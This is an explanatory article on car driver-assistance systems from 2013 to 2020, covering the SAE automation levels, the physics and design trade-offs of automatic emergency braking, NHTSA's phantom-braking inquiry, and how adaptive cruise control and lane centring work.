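# Driver assistance in cars built from 2013 to 2020: how control passed from driver to car, and whether it made driving safer

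## What could a car do for the driver in 2013, and what was the driver still expected to do?

Driver assistance is equipment that does part of the driving, or warns of danger, while a person stays at the wheel. Carmakers have sold these aids since the late 1990s, at first one at a time, beginning with cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead, then alarms for an imminent crash, then cameras that detected lane markings. In 2013 Mercedes-Benz began selling a car that could steer and control its speed at the same time. *A Brief History of Automated Driving* (Becker, 2020) counts this as the first production system of its kind. Tesla followed with Autopilot in 2015, and many other carmakers had similar systems by 2020. On a motorway, these systems could keep a car in its lane and at a steady distance from the traffic ahead for long stretches. The driver still had to supervise by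 watching the road and the system and being ready to act at once.

Many of these cars are still on the road, and people still disagree about whether their drivers kept supervising them and whether the cars crashed less. Both disputes depend on which parts of driving the cars took over.

### The parts of driving

The usual vocabulary comes from document J3016 of SAE International, a professional association of engineers that writes technical standards. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, divides driving into three kinds of effort, following a proposal J. A. Michon made in 1985. Strategic effort is deciding whether to make a trip, when to go, and by what route. Tactical effort covers decisions in traffic, such as whether to overtake and how fast to go. Operational effort is the constant split-second corrections that keep a car in its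 lane and prevent it from hitting the car ahead.

The levels of automation concern only the tactical and operational parts, which together make up the "dynamic driving task". It has six components:

- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- watching the surroundings, which includes recognising what is there and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals

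Besides the six jobs, somebody has to resume driving or bring the car to a safe stop when something breaks or the car leaves the conditions its system can handle. Engineers call this the fallback. A system that drives well on a clear motorway may still be unable to deal with its own failure.

Those conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the maker designed a system, are called its operational design domain. An adaptive cruise control's domain might be motorways in fair weather. According to SAE International, systems at Levels 3 and 4 must not operate outside their domain. This requirement doesn't apply to systems at Levels 1 and 2, so a driver may be able to switch one on in conditions it wasn't designed for. The driver is responsible for deciding whether it is suitable to use there.

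### What each level gives to the car

The SAE scale runs from 0 to 5 and sorts systems by who does what.

| Level | Steering and speed control | Watching for hazards and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
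| 2, partial automation | System does both | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person at the wheel, when asked | Limited |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The entry for steering and speed differs between Levels 1 and 2, but the next two entries are the same. SAE International lists four duties for the driver at Level 1: do any driving the system does not, supervise the system and intervene as necessary, judge when to switch it on or off, and take over all the driving immediately when required. It lists the same four duties at Level 2, in almost identical words. A Level 2 driver therefore has less steering and speed control to do, but must supervise the system as much as a Level 1 driver.

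The driver has to supervise a Level 2 system because it detects only some of what matters. It has to find lane lines to steer and a vehicle ahead to keep a gap, and it cannot recognise or respond to some other events. The driver must watch for all of those events and act when they occur.

At Level 3, the person does not have to watch but must be able to respond to a request to intervene. SAE International illustrates the difference with a ringing telephone, which people notice even if they weren't listening for it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request. Audi developed a Level 3 system for its 2017 A8, but according to Becker, it never became available in the US or Europe.

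A level on the scale applies to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can be at Level 0 on the way to the motorway and at Level 2 once there. The level describes what the maker designed the feature to do, and SAE International acknowledges that no test or set of tests can establish it conclusively. A feature that performs badly keeps its level, because "Level 2" describes how the driver and the car divide the work and doesn't measure how well the car steers.

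### The aids on sale by about 2012

Adaptive cruise control keeps a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead. A radar measures that vehicle's distance and relative speed, and a controller adjusts the car's speed to hold the gap without exceeding a maximum the driver has set. The gap is measured in seconds, so the distance grows with speed. A two-second gap is 40 metres at 72 km/h and 60 metres at 108 km/h. Becker dates these systems to luxury cars of the late 1990s. Ordinary cruise control, which is much older, holds a set speed regardless of traffic.

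Forward collision warning alerts the driver when the car is about to hit something ahead. It arrived a few years after adaptive cruise control. Early versions used the same radar, and their warnings escalated as the danger grew.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when the car's computer predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted enough. Early low-speed versions, such as Volvo's City Safety, reached the market around 2010 and used cheap short-range lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

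Lane departure warning usually uses a camera to find the painted lines and alerts a driver who drifts across one. Lane departure prevention also briefly steers or brakes to correct the drift. Of the three systems, only lane centring steers the car along the road, using small, continuous steering inputs to keep it near the middle of its lane.

Brand names for the lane aids overlap badly, and so do the terms engineers use. Becker treats "lane keeping" and "lane centering" as near-synonyms, while SAE International classes lane keeping assistance as a momentary intervention and lane centering as Level 1 automation. Becker's dates, from his company's blog, are also rough. He puts the first camera-based lane systems in the 2000s in one passage and at about 2010 in another.

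### Acting in an emergency and driving continuously

The distinction between a brief correction and continuous steering matters beyond lane aids. SAE International divides driver aids into alerts, momentary interventions to avoid a crash, and sustained automation. Only sustained automation gets a level above 0. "Sustained" means that the system does its part of the driving both during events on the road and between them. AEB does not qualify, because it may do nothing for months and then brake for a second or two. Neither does electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Ordinary cruise control does not qualify either, because it does not respond to events.

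With AEB and the other crash-avoidance features, the driver still steers, brakes and watches the road as in any other car, and the feature serves as a backup. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about a feature's effect by comparing the crashes of otherwise similar cars with and without it, and the comparison is fairly straightforward despite some complications.

Partial automation changes the driver's job for as long as it is on. The system may follow traffic more steadily than a person would, but the driver may pay less attention, and a crash rate reflects both effects. Drivers also choose when to switch it on, often on motorways, which have fewer crashes per kilometre than other roads. Cars with partial automation usually have automatic emergency braking (AEB) as well, so a low crash rate may be due more to AEB than to the automated steering. Good results for AEB are therefore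 not evidence that partial automation is safe, even when both use the same radar and camera.

### How the scale came about

In 2013 there was no agreed scale. The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published one at the end of May that year, as Roads & Bridges reported in *AUTOMATED VEHICLES* (2013). It had five levels, from 0 to 4. NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* puts warnings alone at Level 0, and automatic braking, stability control and plain cruise control at Level 1. The SAE scale puts those three at Level 0, so "Level 1" in an American document from 2013 may not mean what it came to mean later.

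NHTSA's criterion for Level 2 was that the driver could have hands off the wheel and a foot off the pedals at the same time, within the system's design conditions. The driver was still responsible for monitoring the road, and the system could "relinquish control with no advance warning". This definition already contained the difficulty of partial automation, since a driver with nothing to do physically had to be ready to take full control without notice.

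SAE International issued the first version of J3016 in January 2014. Its main model was the set of levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had defined in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. The SAE committee largely adopted those levels and added a sixth for full automation.

Later revisions have changed the wording more than the substance. SAE International (2016) kept the names, numbers and distinctions of 2014 but clarified Levels 0 to 2 and what the scale does not cover. The US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, adopted the SAE definitions as the single federal standard, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOT Releases Policy for Driverless Vehicle Testing and Deployment on US Roads*. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2018) grouped Levels 1 and 2 under the term "driver support" because these features support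 a driver and do not replace one. The international standards body ISO joined the work for the 2021 edition, and SAE International listed a clearer border between Levels 3 and 4 among that edition's notable changes.

The newest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026), states the driver's duty more directly. It changes the short description of Level 2 from "Partial Driving Automation" to driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". Drivers already had this duty, but the committee evidently decided that the description should mention it.

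### One trip in two cars

Suppose someone drives the same stretch of motorway twice, first in an ordinary car from 2012 and then in a well-equipped one from 2020. The 2012 car has plain cruise control. It also has stability control, which NHTSA required on new light vehicles in the US from the 2011 model year. The 2020 car has adaptive cruise control, lane centring, automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane departure prevention.

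The drivers of the 2012 car and the 2020 car do much the same thing on the slip road. Each looks for a gap, accelerates and merges. Once in lane, the driver of the 2012 car sets the cruise control and keeps steering. The driver of the 2020 car switches on the systems that control speed and steering, and the car then makes most of the small corrections to both.

When a slow lorry appears ahead, the driver of the older car must notice it and brake. The newer car uses adaptive cruise control to slow down and follow the lorry without any action from the driver, who must still check that it does so. In a bend, the system may fail to keep its distance from the lorry, and the driver then has to see the gap closing and brake. SAE International uses this example to define supervision.

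The cars then reach roadworks with worn markings. These are a nuisance for the driver of the 2012 car. In the 2020 car, the camera may lose the lines and the lane centring may switch off, leaving the driver to steer. The driver of either car has to spot and avoid any debris in the lane beyond the roadworks. AEB may help, depending on the object and the car's speed. At the exit, the driver of the 2020 car takes over the whole task again, while the driver of the 2012 car carries on as before.

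For most of the trip, then, the car took over steering within the lane and controlling speed, while the driver still had to watch for hazards and act as the fallback. The table of levels does not capture another change. In the 2012 car, steering kept drivers watching the road whether they meant to or not, because they would soon feel the car wander if they looked away for long. In the 2020 car, watching is a separate task, and for many kilometres nothing happens to a driver who neglects it.

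### What "less supervision" can mean

A claim that these cars need less supervision may be about what the law requires, what the equipment can do or how drivers behave. Each can change without the others, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

Partial automation did not give drivers legal permission to stop watching the road. An SAE level does not settle what the law allows, since SAE International calls its levels "technical rather than legal" and notes that words such as "driver" may have a different meaning in law.

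Cars can also differ in how strictly they enforce supervision, whatever the law requires. They do this with a driver-engagement check, such as a sensor for force on the steering wheel or a camera aimed at the driver's face. Some Level 2 cars will brake to a full stop if the driver shows no sign of supervising. Others may be more lenient, which makes neglect easier but not lawful. SAE International considers such checks useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, because experience with Level 1 features had shown no significant misuse. Since the driver's listed duties are practically identical at Levels 1 and 2, this suggests that people begin to neglect supervision when the car takes over both steering and speed.

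The levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, not what drivers actually do. A driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on "still has the role of driver", in the words of SAE International, "even while s/he is neglecting it". People in ordinary cars also look away for short periods to tune the radio or read a road sign, and they still drive competently, so it is more useful to compare drivers with the system on to similar drivers without it than to expect perfect attention. How the two groups compared was an open question in 2013, even for the regulator. NHTSA had only just begun a study of how drivers perform over longer and shorter periods of automation, and expected the first phase to take two years.

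## How does a car decide to brake by itself?

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system repeats one calculation many times a second while the car is moving. It detects the objects ahead, works out which of them are in the car's path, and estimates how soon the car would hit the nearest one. Almost every time, no braking is needed. The difficult part of the design is choosing when to brake, because braking early enough to avoid a collision can mean sometimes braking for things the car would never have hit.

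NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report on an investigation into Tesla's cars, includes forward collision warning in automatic emergency braking (AEB), along with two braking functions. Dynamic brake support adds force when the driver brakes too gently, and crash-imminent braking applies the brakes if the driver does nothing.

### Finding objects and following them

Automatic braking systems commonly used a radar in the grille and a camera behind the rear-view mirror. Volvo says that in its system, the radar detects objects and measures their distance, and the camera determines what type of object each one is.

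Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. If the gap is closing, the echo comes back at a slightly higher frequency, and the size of the shift gives the closing speed. Radar measures direction much less accurately. At 100 metres, a lane 3.5 metres wide spans only about two degrees. Ars Technica's *Why emergency braking systems sometimes hit parked cars and lane dividers* (2018) reported that many systems might not be able to tell whether an object that far away was in the car's own lane or the next one.

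Single measurements are unreliable, so the software links successive ones into a track. *Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems* (Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson, 2002) describes how a prototype Volvo did this. Its software used a Kalman filter to estimate each object's position, speed and rate of turn. The filter predicted where the object would be at the next measurement, compared that prediction with the new measurement, and corrected the estimate, giving more weight to whichever of the two was less uncertain. The sensors supplied new measurements ten times a second.

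The software must then establish whether the object is in the way. On a bend, a parked car may be straight ahead of the bonnet although the road curves past it. Jansson and colleagues projected both the car and the object forward and calculated the probability that they would overlap:

P(collision) = ∬D f(x, y) dx dy

Here f is the probability density of the object's position relative to the car, and D is the set of positions where the two would touch. The engineers repeated the calculation for a series of moments up to 1.5 seconds ahead. They didn't need to look further, because a collision more than 1.5 seconds away could still be avoided.

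### Time and distance

Simpler systems use the time to collision:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

They compare this with the distance the car needs to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration:

stopping distance = v² / 2a

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped car, on a road where it can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. At a steady 20 m/s it would cover those 25 metres in 1.25 seconds, so full braking has to start before the time to collision falls below 1.25 seconds.

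If the brakes take effect only at 16 metres, the car hits the other one. The square of its impact speed is v² − 2ad, where d is the distance left for braking. This gives 400 − 256 = 144, so the car hits at 12 m/s (43 km/h). Late braking still helps, because the car has only 36% as much kinetic energy at 12 m/s as at 20 m/s.

At 30 m/s (108 km/h) the car needs about 56 metres, or 1.9 seconds. Raising the speed by half more than doubles the stopping distance, so a fixed time threshold can't be right at every speed. Stopping distance also depends on grip. If the road allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres, or 2.5 seconds. According to *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021), systems usually set the threshold at about 2 seconds, and one group of researchers proposed raising it on slippery roads.

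Engineers can allow for speed by calculating the deceleration needed to stop in time, v²/2d, where v is the speed and d is the distance available. In the 20 m/s example this is 4 m/s² at 50 metres, 8 m/s² at 25 metres and 12.5 m/s² at 16 metres, which is more than the road's grip allows. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) lists this among the standard measures of threat as the "brake threat number". A closely related rule, from *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019), divides the time needed to brake by the time to collision and triggers an emergency stop when the ratio exceeds 0.99 and a collision is more likely than not.

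If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady speed, the same formulas work with the closing speed in place of the car's own speed. They can mislead if the vehicle ahead changes speed. For example, a car following five metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, but it will almost certainly crash if the car in front brakes hard. Some systems therefore include the acceleration of the vehicle ahead in the prediction.

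### From warning to full braking

Carmakers generally had the car respond in stages, starting with those that disturb the driver least. Volvo Cars' *Collision warning system*, from the V70 manual, describes these stages. The car first warns the driver with a flashing red light and a sound. If the risk grows, it applies the brakes lightly, which the driver may feel as a slight jolt. This readies the brakes for a hard stop, and the car also adds force if the driver is pressing the pedal too gently. Finally, the car brakes automatically, using full force only if limited force isn't enough to avoid the collision. The supplier Bosch also uses a short jerk of the brakes as a warning, according to its *The automatic emergency braking protects against rear-end collisions*.

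Mercedes-Benz published timings for its PRE-SAFE Brake system, which Auto123 reported as a warning 2.6 seconds before the expected impact, partial braking at 1.6 seconds and full braking at 0.6 seconds. Euro NCAP (2010), the European crash-test programme, gave nearly the same figures for the warning and partial braking, and added that the car tightened the seat belts as partial braking began. Partial braking slowed the car at up to 0.4 g, or about 4 m/s², according to FenderBender's *Mercedes Autonomous Braking Can Reduce Crash Severity*.

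With those timings, and assuming that the brakes respond instantly, the car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped one warns its driver at 52 metres. A driver who brakes hard within about 1.3 seconds of the warning can still stop. If the driver does not brake, partial braking starts at 32 metres and slows the car to between 14 and 15 m/s by the time full braking begins, a little under 9 metres from the stopped car. The car hits at roughly 8.6 m/s, or 31 km/h, having lost more than half of its speed without any help from the driver.

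### Why designers made the car wait

The car could have braked fully at 25 metres and hit nothing, but Jansson and colleagues described a conflict between avoiding all collisions and the aim to "never do a faulty intervention". They gave the second aim priority because drivers would not accept a system that braked wrongly and the law required that it create no hazards of its own. In their design, the car braked only when the driver could no longer avoid the collision by braking or steering.

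Drivers often approach a slower vehicle quickly and then change lanes. If a car braked by itself at the last moment when braking alone could prevent a collision, it would interrupt many of these manoeuvres, because at higher speeds a driver can still swerve after it is too late to stop. The time needed to move sideways by a car's width hardly depends on speed, so the distance needed to swerve grows in proportion to speed, while stopping distance grows with the square of speed. For an obstacle two metres wide, Jansson and colleagues found that the two distances were equal at around 50 km/h.

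The table is based on an assumed braking rate of 8 m/s², brakes that respond instantly and a swerve that takes 0.8 seconds. With these values, braking and swerving would take the same distance at 46 km/h.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve | Impact speed if the car waits until the driver can do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6 m | 8 m | 0 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m | 16 m | 12 m/s |
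| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56 m | 24 m | about 23 m/s |

In town, the car can in principle wait for the driver to act and still stop in time. On a motorway, the same rule only lets it soften the crash. Real equipment did worse than the table, since each tenth of a second of delay at 20 m/s uses up two metres. When Jansson and colleagues drove their prototype at an inflatable car at 30 to 70 km/h, it slowed by only 10 to 17 km/h before impact. Its braking reached 5 to 7 m/s², and the engineers estimated that brakes which quickly reached 10 m/s² would have cut its speed by about another 10 km/h.

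Mercedes-Benz gave a different reason for waiting. Auto123 quoted a company product planner as saying research showed that full braking earlier than 0.6 seconds before impact caused drivers to jerk the steering wheel or do something else that made matters worse. He was defending his company's product and the article didn't identify the research, so this is weaker support for waiting than the argument about swerving.

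Designers also had to decide what the car should do when the driver reacts. Tesla told NHTSA that its system switched off when it detected that the driver might be steering or braking to avoid the crash. Volvo's manual describes automatic braking that works whether or not the driver is braking. Tesla's choice is better for a driver who is handling the emergency well, and Volvo's for one who doesn't brake hard enough.

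Some makers departed from the strict rule and designed their systems to prevent crashes outright. In 2016 AAA, the American motoring organisation, compared these systems with ones meant only to make crashes less severe. At speeds under 30 mph (48 km/h), the systems designed to prevent crashes avoided 60% of them, compared with 33% for the others (Fortune, 2016). More than two-thirds of American drivers who knew of the technology believed it would avoid a crash without their help.

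### Why stopped vehicles and crossing lorries were hard

Radar detects many things that a car will never hit. Signs, bridges, barriers and parked cars all return echoes, and small metal objects can return strong ones. According to Tesla, the bottom of a drinks can may look like "a large and dangerous object" (Fortune, 2016). Radar measures direction poorly, so it often can't distinguish the few stationary objects on the road from the many beside or above it.

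Radar can, however, easily tell when an object is stationary. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s and an object straight ahead is getting closer at 30 m/s, the object is standing still. The designers of early adaptive cruise control therefore had the system ignore anything that wasn't moving, as Ars Technica explained. Almost everything that matters on a motorway is moving, and the designers relied on the driver to deal with anything that wasn't.

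The filter remained in later cars. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, from an owner's manual, warns that the cruise control does not react when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle. The system treats that vehicle as a stationary object because it never detected it moving. A car that brakes to a halt while the radar is tracking it is easier to handle, because the software has a record of it moving.

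AEB did brake for stationary objects, but usually only at lower speeds. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst and former automotive engineer, told Ars Technica that systems would generally stop for a stationary object at 30 mph but ignore a stationary car when the closing speed was above about 50 mph (80 km/h). The manual for another Volvo, the V40, also titled *Collision warning system*, gave 70 km/h as the limit for effective braking for stationary or slow vehicles.

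Stopping distances explain the limit. At 10 m/s the car can wait to brake until an object is about 6 metres away and clearly in its lane. At 30 m/s it must start braking at 56 metres, where a sign beside a bend is much harder to distinguish from a stopped lorry. Braking by mistake is also more dangerous at that speed, because the driver behind may not be able to stop.

Bridges were especially difficult because, where a road dips under one, the bridge appears to be directly ahead. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reported that by the time the road's slope changes and the car can detect that it will pass underneath, it is too late to brake for a real obstacle. Tesla proposed having its cars record where such objects stood and what drivers did there, then building a list of signs and bridges that were safe to pass.

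The more common remedy was a second sensor. Tesla's AEB braked only if radar and camera agreed, according to NHTSA. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle once in a thousand cases, and their errors are independent. Both will do so only once in a million cases. But if each also misses 5% of real obstacles, the car will fail to brake for nearly 10% of obstacles because at least one sensor has missed them. This happened with the prototype Volvo, whose laser sensor failed to detect the inflatable car. The system did not brake, although the radar was working.

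Tesla announced in *Upgrading Autopilot* (September 2016) that radar could become a primary sensor, without the camera having to confirm what it detected. But Tesla later told the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that automatic emergency braking still required the radar and camera to agree, according to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). That report covers a 2018 crash in which a 2014 Model S struck a parked fire engine after the vehicle ahead changed lanes. The car detected the obstacle 0.49 seconds before impact and did not brake automatically.

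Radar and cameras both failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The lorry moves sideways, so the radar measures the same closing speed as it would for a bridge. The camera software in Tesla's cars had learned to recognise vehicles from pictures of their rear ends, which don't look like the side of a trailer. The car also has less time to react, because a crossing vehicle may enter the sensors' field of view only moments before the crash.

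This gap was industry-wide. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers whether any of their AEB systems up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing vehicles, and none said yes. It also tested a Tesla Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both cars avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. A project sponsored by NHTSA had found the same weakness in 2011, and its engineers warned that making AEB respond to crossing vehicles could also make it brake unnecessarily more often.

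### Braking for nothing

The opposite error is "phantom braking", in which a car slows sharply with nothing in its way. US regulators received hundreds of complaints about AEB, some from drivers whose cars had stopped abruptly on clear highways, according to Fortune (2022).

In February 2022 NHTSA opened a large inquiry into a different function, in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) records that the agency had received 354 complaints in nine months. By early May it had 758, according to its letter to Tesla (2022). The final count was 1,182 complaints to NHTSA and 25,731 incidents reported to Tesla, among 695,000 cars.

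NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case, attributes the braking to adaptive cruise control and the Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems built on it. The braking did not occur when these systems were off, and NHTSA called it "separate and distinct" from automatic emergency braking (AEB). Both adaptive cruise control and AEB still involve a trade-off between missing an obstacle and braking for one that isn't there.

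In a typical case of false braking, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. The midpoints of those ranges give a deceleration of a little over 3 m/s², not far below the partial braking of the Mercedes system. Many drivers reported false braking on sunny days with shadows on the road. NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. False braking still occurred in cars that no longer used radar, where radar echoes from bridges can't explain it.

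NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2 July 2026). The agency had identified no collisions. The cars had stayed in their lanes and had not come to a complete stop, and drivers had typically overridden the braking with the accelerator. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, and incident reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

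None of the many reports involved a collision, which is good evidence that the braking seldom caused a crash. The falling number of reports is weaker evidence that the braking had become rare, because NHTSA observed that complaints had risen around recalls and news coverage, and drivers who have grown used to a fault may stop reporting it. The agency cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and stated that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

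## How were speed control and steering joined into one system?

Adaptive cruise control and lane centring, unlike automatic emergency braking (AEB), work the whole time they are on. Each uses a feedback loop in which the car measures how far it is from where it should be, makes a small correction, and measures again a moment later. The first partial automation systems ran both loops at once. Carmakers then added functions that neither loop provided, such as choosing how fast to take a bend and when to change lanes.

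### Keeping a gap

Adaptive cruise control works out the gap it should keep from the car's speed:

desired gap = minimum gap + time gap × speed

The minimum gap is the space the car would leave at a standstill. The controller then chooses an acceleration:

acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of vehicle ahead − own speed)

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to each error. The first term corrects the distance, and the second slows the car as soon as the vehicle ahead is moving more slowly, before the gap has shrunk much.

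Carmakers don't publish their control software, so Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues fitted this rule to the behaviour of seven 2018 models from two makes (*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, 2019). For a full-size saloon on its closest following setting, they estimated a minimum gap of 8.03 metres, a time gap of 0.819 seconds, a k₁ of 0.052 and a k₂ of 0.338. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the desired gap is 8.03 + 0.819 × 25, or 28.5 metres. On the longest setting it is about 57 metres.

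Suppose the saloon is following at the correct gap of 28.5 metres when the vehicle ahead slows from 25 to 22 m/s. The speed difference is −3 m/s, so the saloon slows at 0.338 × 3, or about 1 m/s². If another car instead moves into the lane 20 metres ahead, also travelling at 25 m/s, the gap is 8.5 metres too short, and the saloon slows at only 0.44 m/s². The saloon drops back so gently that a nervous driver might well brake first.

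The rule also has to allow for delay. The saloon's estimated delay was nearly a second, and late reactions can make a slowdown grow along a line of cars. Gunter and colleagues drove seven of these saloons behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each saloon braked harder than the one in front, and the 6 mph reduction grew to 25 mph by the end of the line. The last car fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its adaptive cruise control worked, and its driver had to take over.

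According to the fitted equations, all seven models amplified slowdowns in this way. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found the same for a 2015 luxury electric car in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, but calculated that a moderately long line of such cars could still damp some disturbances. Human drivers cause the same waves, and neither study shows that adaptive cruise control makes them worse. But a small slowdown several cars ahead may mean that a driver following at a steady speed suddenly has to deal with hard braking or take over.

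### Keeping to the lane

Lane centring depends on the car's offset, which is its distance from the middle of the lane, and its heading, which is the angle between the car and the lane. Software estimates both from the position and direction of the painted lines in a camera image.

There isn't much room for error. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a simulation study of automated steering, uses a lane 3.5 metres wide and a Tesla Model 3 that measures 2.164 metres across the mirrors. That leaves 0.67 metres on each side. If the front wheels point slightly the wrong way, the heading error grows steadily, and the offset grows with the square of time:

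offset = speed² × steering error × time² / (2 × wheelbase)

The steering error in the formula is in radians. With a wheelbase of 2.9 metres, a speed of 30 m/s and an error of a tenth of a degree, the car is 27 centimetres off course after one second and touches the line after about 1.6 seconds. At half the speed, it takes twice as long to reach the line. These times are approximate because the formula ignores tyre slip.

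A simple controller combines three terms, counting left as positive:

steering angle = angle needed for the bend − a × offset − b × heading

The first term is the wheelbase divided by the radius of the bend, in radians. For a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it is about a third of a degree. The other two terms correct the car's position.

The controller needs both the offset and the heading error, as an example with illustrative values of 0.1 degrees per metre for a and 0.15 for b shows. On a straight road, a car 0.4 metres left of centre and parallel to the lane steers 0.04 degrees to the right. Halfway back, it is 0.2 metres left of centre and points 0.2 degrees to the right. The offset term is now 0.02 degrees to the right and the heading term is 0.03 degrees to the left, so the car is already straightening up. With the offset term alone, it would keep steering right, cross the centre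 at an angle and weave from side to side. *An Optimized Density-Based Lane Keeping System for A Cost-Efficient Autonomous Vehicle Platform* (2025), which describes a small robot car, also concludes that the controller must use both errors.

Camera estimates of a car's heading can be rough. *Advances in centerline estimation for autonomous lateral control* (2020) reports heading errors of about 3 degrees from a camera system on an experimental vehicle. A car that really pointed 3 degrees off its lane at 30 m/s would move sideways by 1.6 metres every second. Some of the tests involved deliberate swerves, which are much harder to measure than ordinary motorway driving, but a production car still shouldn't react fully to every image.

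The camera can also lose sight of lane lines, especially in heavy traffic, where other vehicles hide them. Mercedes-Benz therefore had the camera follow both the curve of the markings and the vehicle in front, according to Mercedes-Benz Japan's *Fully Remodeled Mercedes-Benz S-Class* (2013). Clark's *Top 20 Mercedes-Benz Assistance Programs* (2012) explained that at low speeds the car could steer by that vehicle alone. However, a vehicle ahead isn't always a good guide to the lane, because its driver may be drifting or leaving the road.

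### When the driver turns the wheel too

The system usually steers through the power steering motor, so it and the driver act on the same wheel. *OpenLKA* (2025), a collection of driving data from production cars, notes that lane keeping systems may control the steering angle, the turning force (torque), or both. If the motor applies a limited torque towards the lane centre, the driver can push against it and hold the car to one side, but if it holds the wheel at a particular angle, the driver has to struggle against it to steer differently.

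Carmakers had to decide what happens when the driver does push. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, tested this with a gentle move from one side of the lane to the other. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes three responses:

- Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Ford's later BlueCruise keep helping while the driver chooses the position in the lane.
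- General Motors' Super Cruise stops steering and can resume by itself, but only after the driver has returned to the centre and stopped steering. Even then there may be a lag.
- Tesla's Autopilot stops steering until the driver switches it on again.

There is a case for a system cancelling when the driver steers, because a firm pull on the wheel may mean that the driver has seen a hazard, and a motor pulling the other way would be dangerous. But drivers also move over slightly to give a lorry more room, and a system that cancels when they do this penalises them for helping to steer. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) criticised Tesla for cancelling after minor adjustments and several other makers for systems that resisted harmless ones. It recommended light resistance near the centre of the lane and more towards the edge.

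IIHS later surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla cars who regularly used partial automation. It showed them a film of a car passing a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners of the systems that share steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the trailer had been weaving. Each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that didn't, so hands-free driving alone doesn't explain the result. But the owners were answering about imagined situations, and Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in other ways.

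In the same survey, owners of all the systems tended to believe that their system stayed on while they steered, including owners whose cars switched off the automated steering when they did so.

This mistake is easy to make if only the steering stops. Speed control still slows the car for traffic and speeds it up again, so the car feels much as it did before. A Tesla driver could use speed control alone but not steering alone, as the NTSB explained in its report on a fatal 2016 crash in Florida. The Tesla's display showed a blue speedometer on one side when speed control was active. The steering symbol, on the other side, was blue when steering was active and grey when it was available but not in use.

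A driver might nudge the wheel to pass a lorry at 30 m/s, unintentionally cancel the automatic steering and then relax. If the car is pointing half a degree away from the lane's direction, it moves sideways at about a quarter of a metre per second and reaches the line in roughly two and a half seconds. The car's speed gives the driver no warning. Braking is a clearer way to take over because the driver feels the car begin to slow. Motor Authority reported that a tap on the brake switched off the system in the 2013 Mercedes, as it did with ordinary cruise control. Accidental cancellation of the steering later featured in crash investigations.

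### From Mercedes-Benz to Cadillac

In the 2013 S-Class, Mercedes-Benz added Steering Assist to Distronic Plus, a speed control that could already follow traffic down to a standstill. Its launch material promised that the system would take "the burden off the driver when it comes to lane guidance" and follow vehicles in traffic jams automatically (Mercedes-Benz, 2013). The car now made small steering corrections as well as controlling its speed, so a driver in a queue no longer had to work the pedals and adjust the wheel every few seconds.

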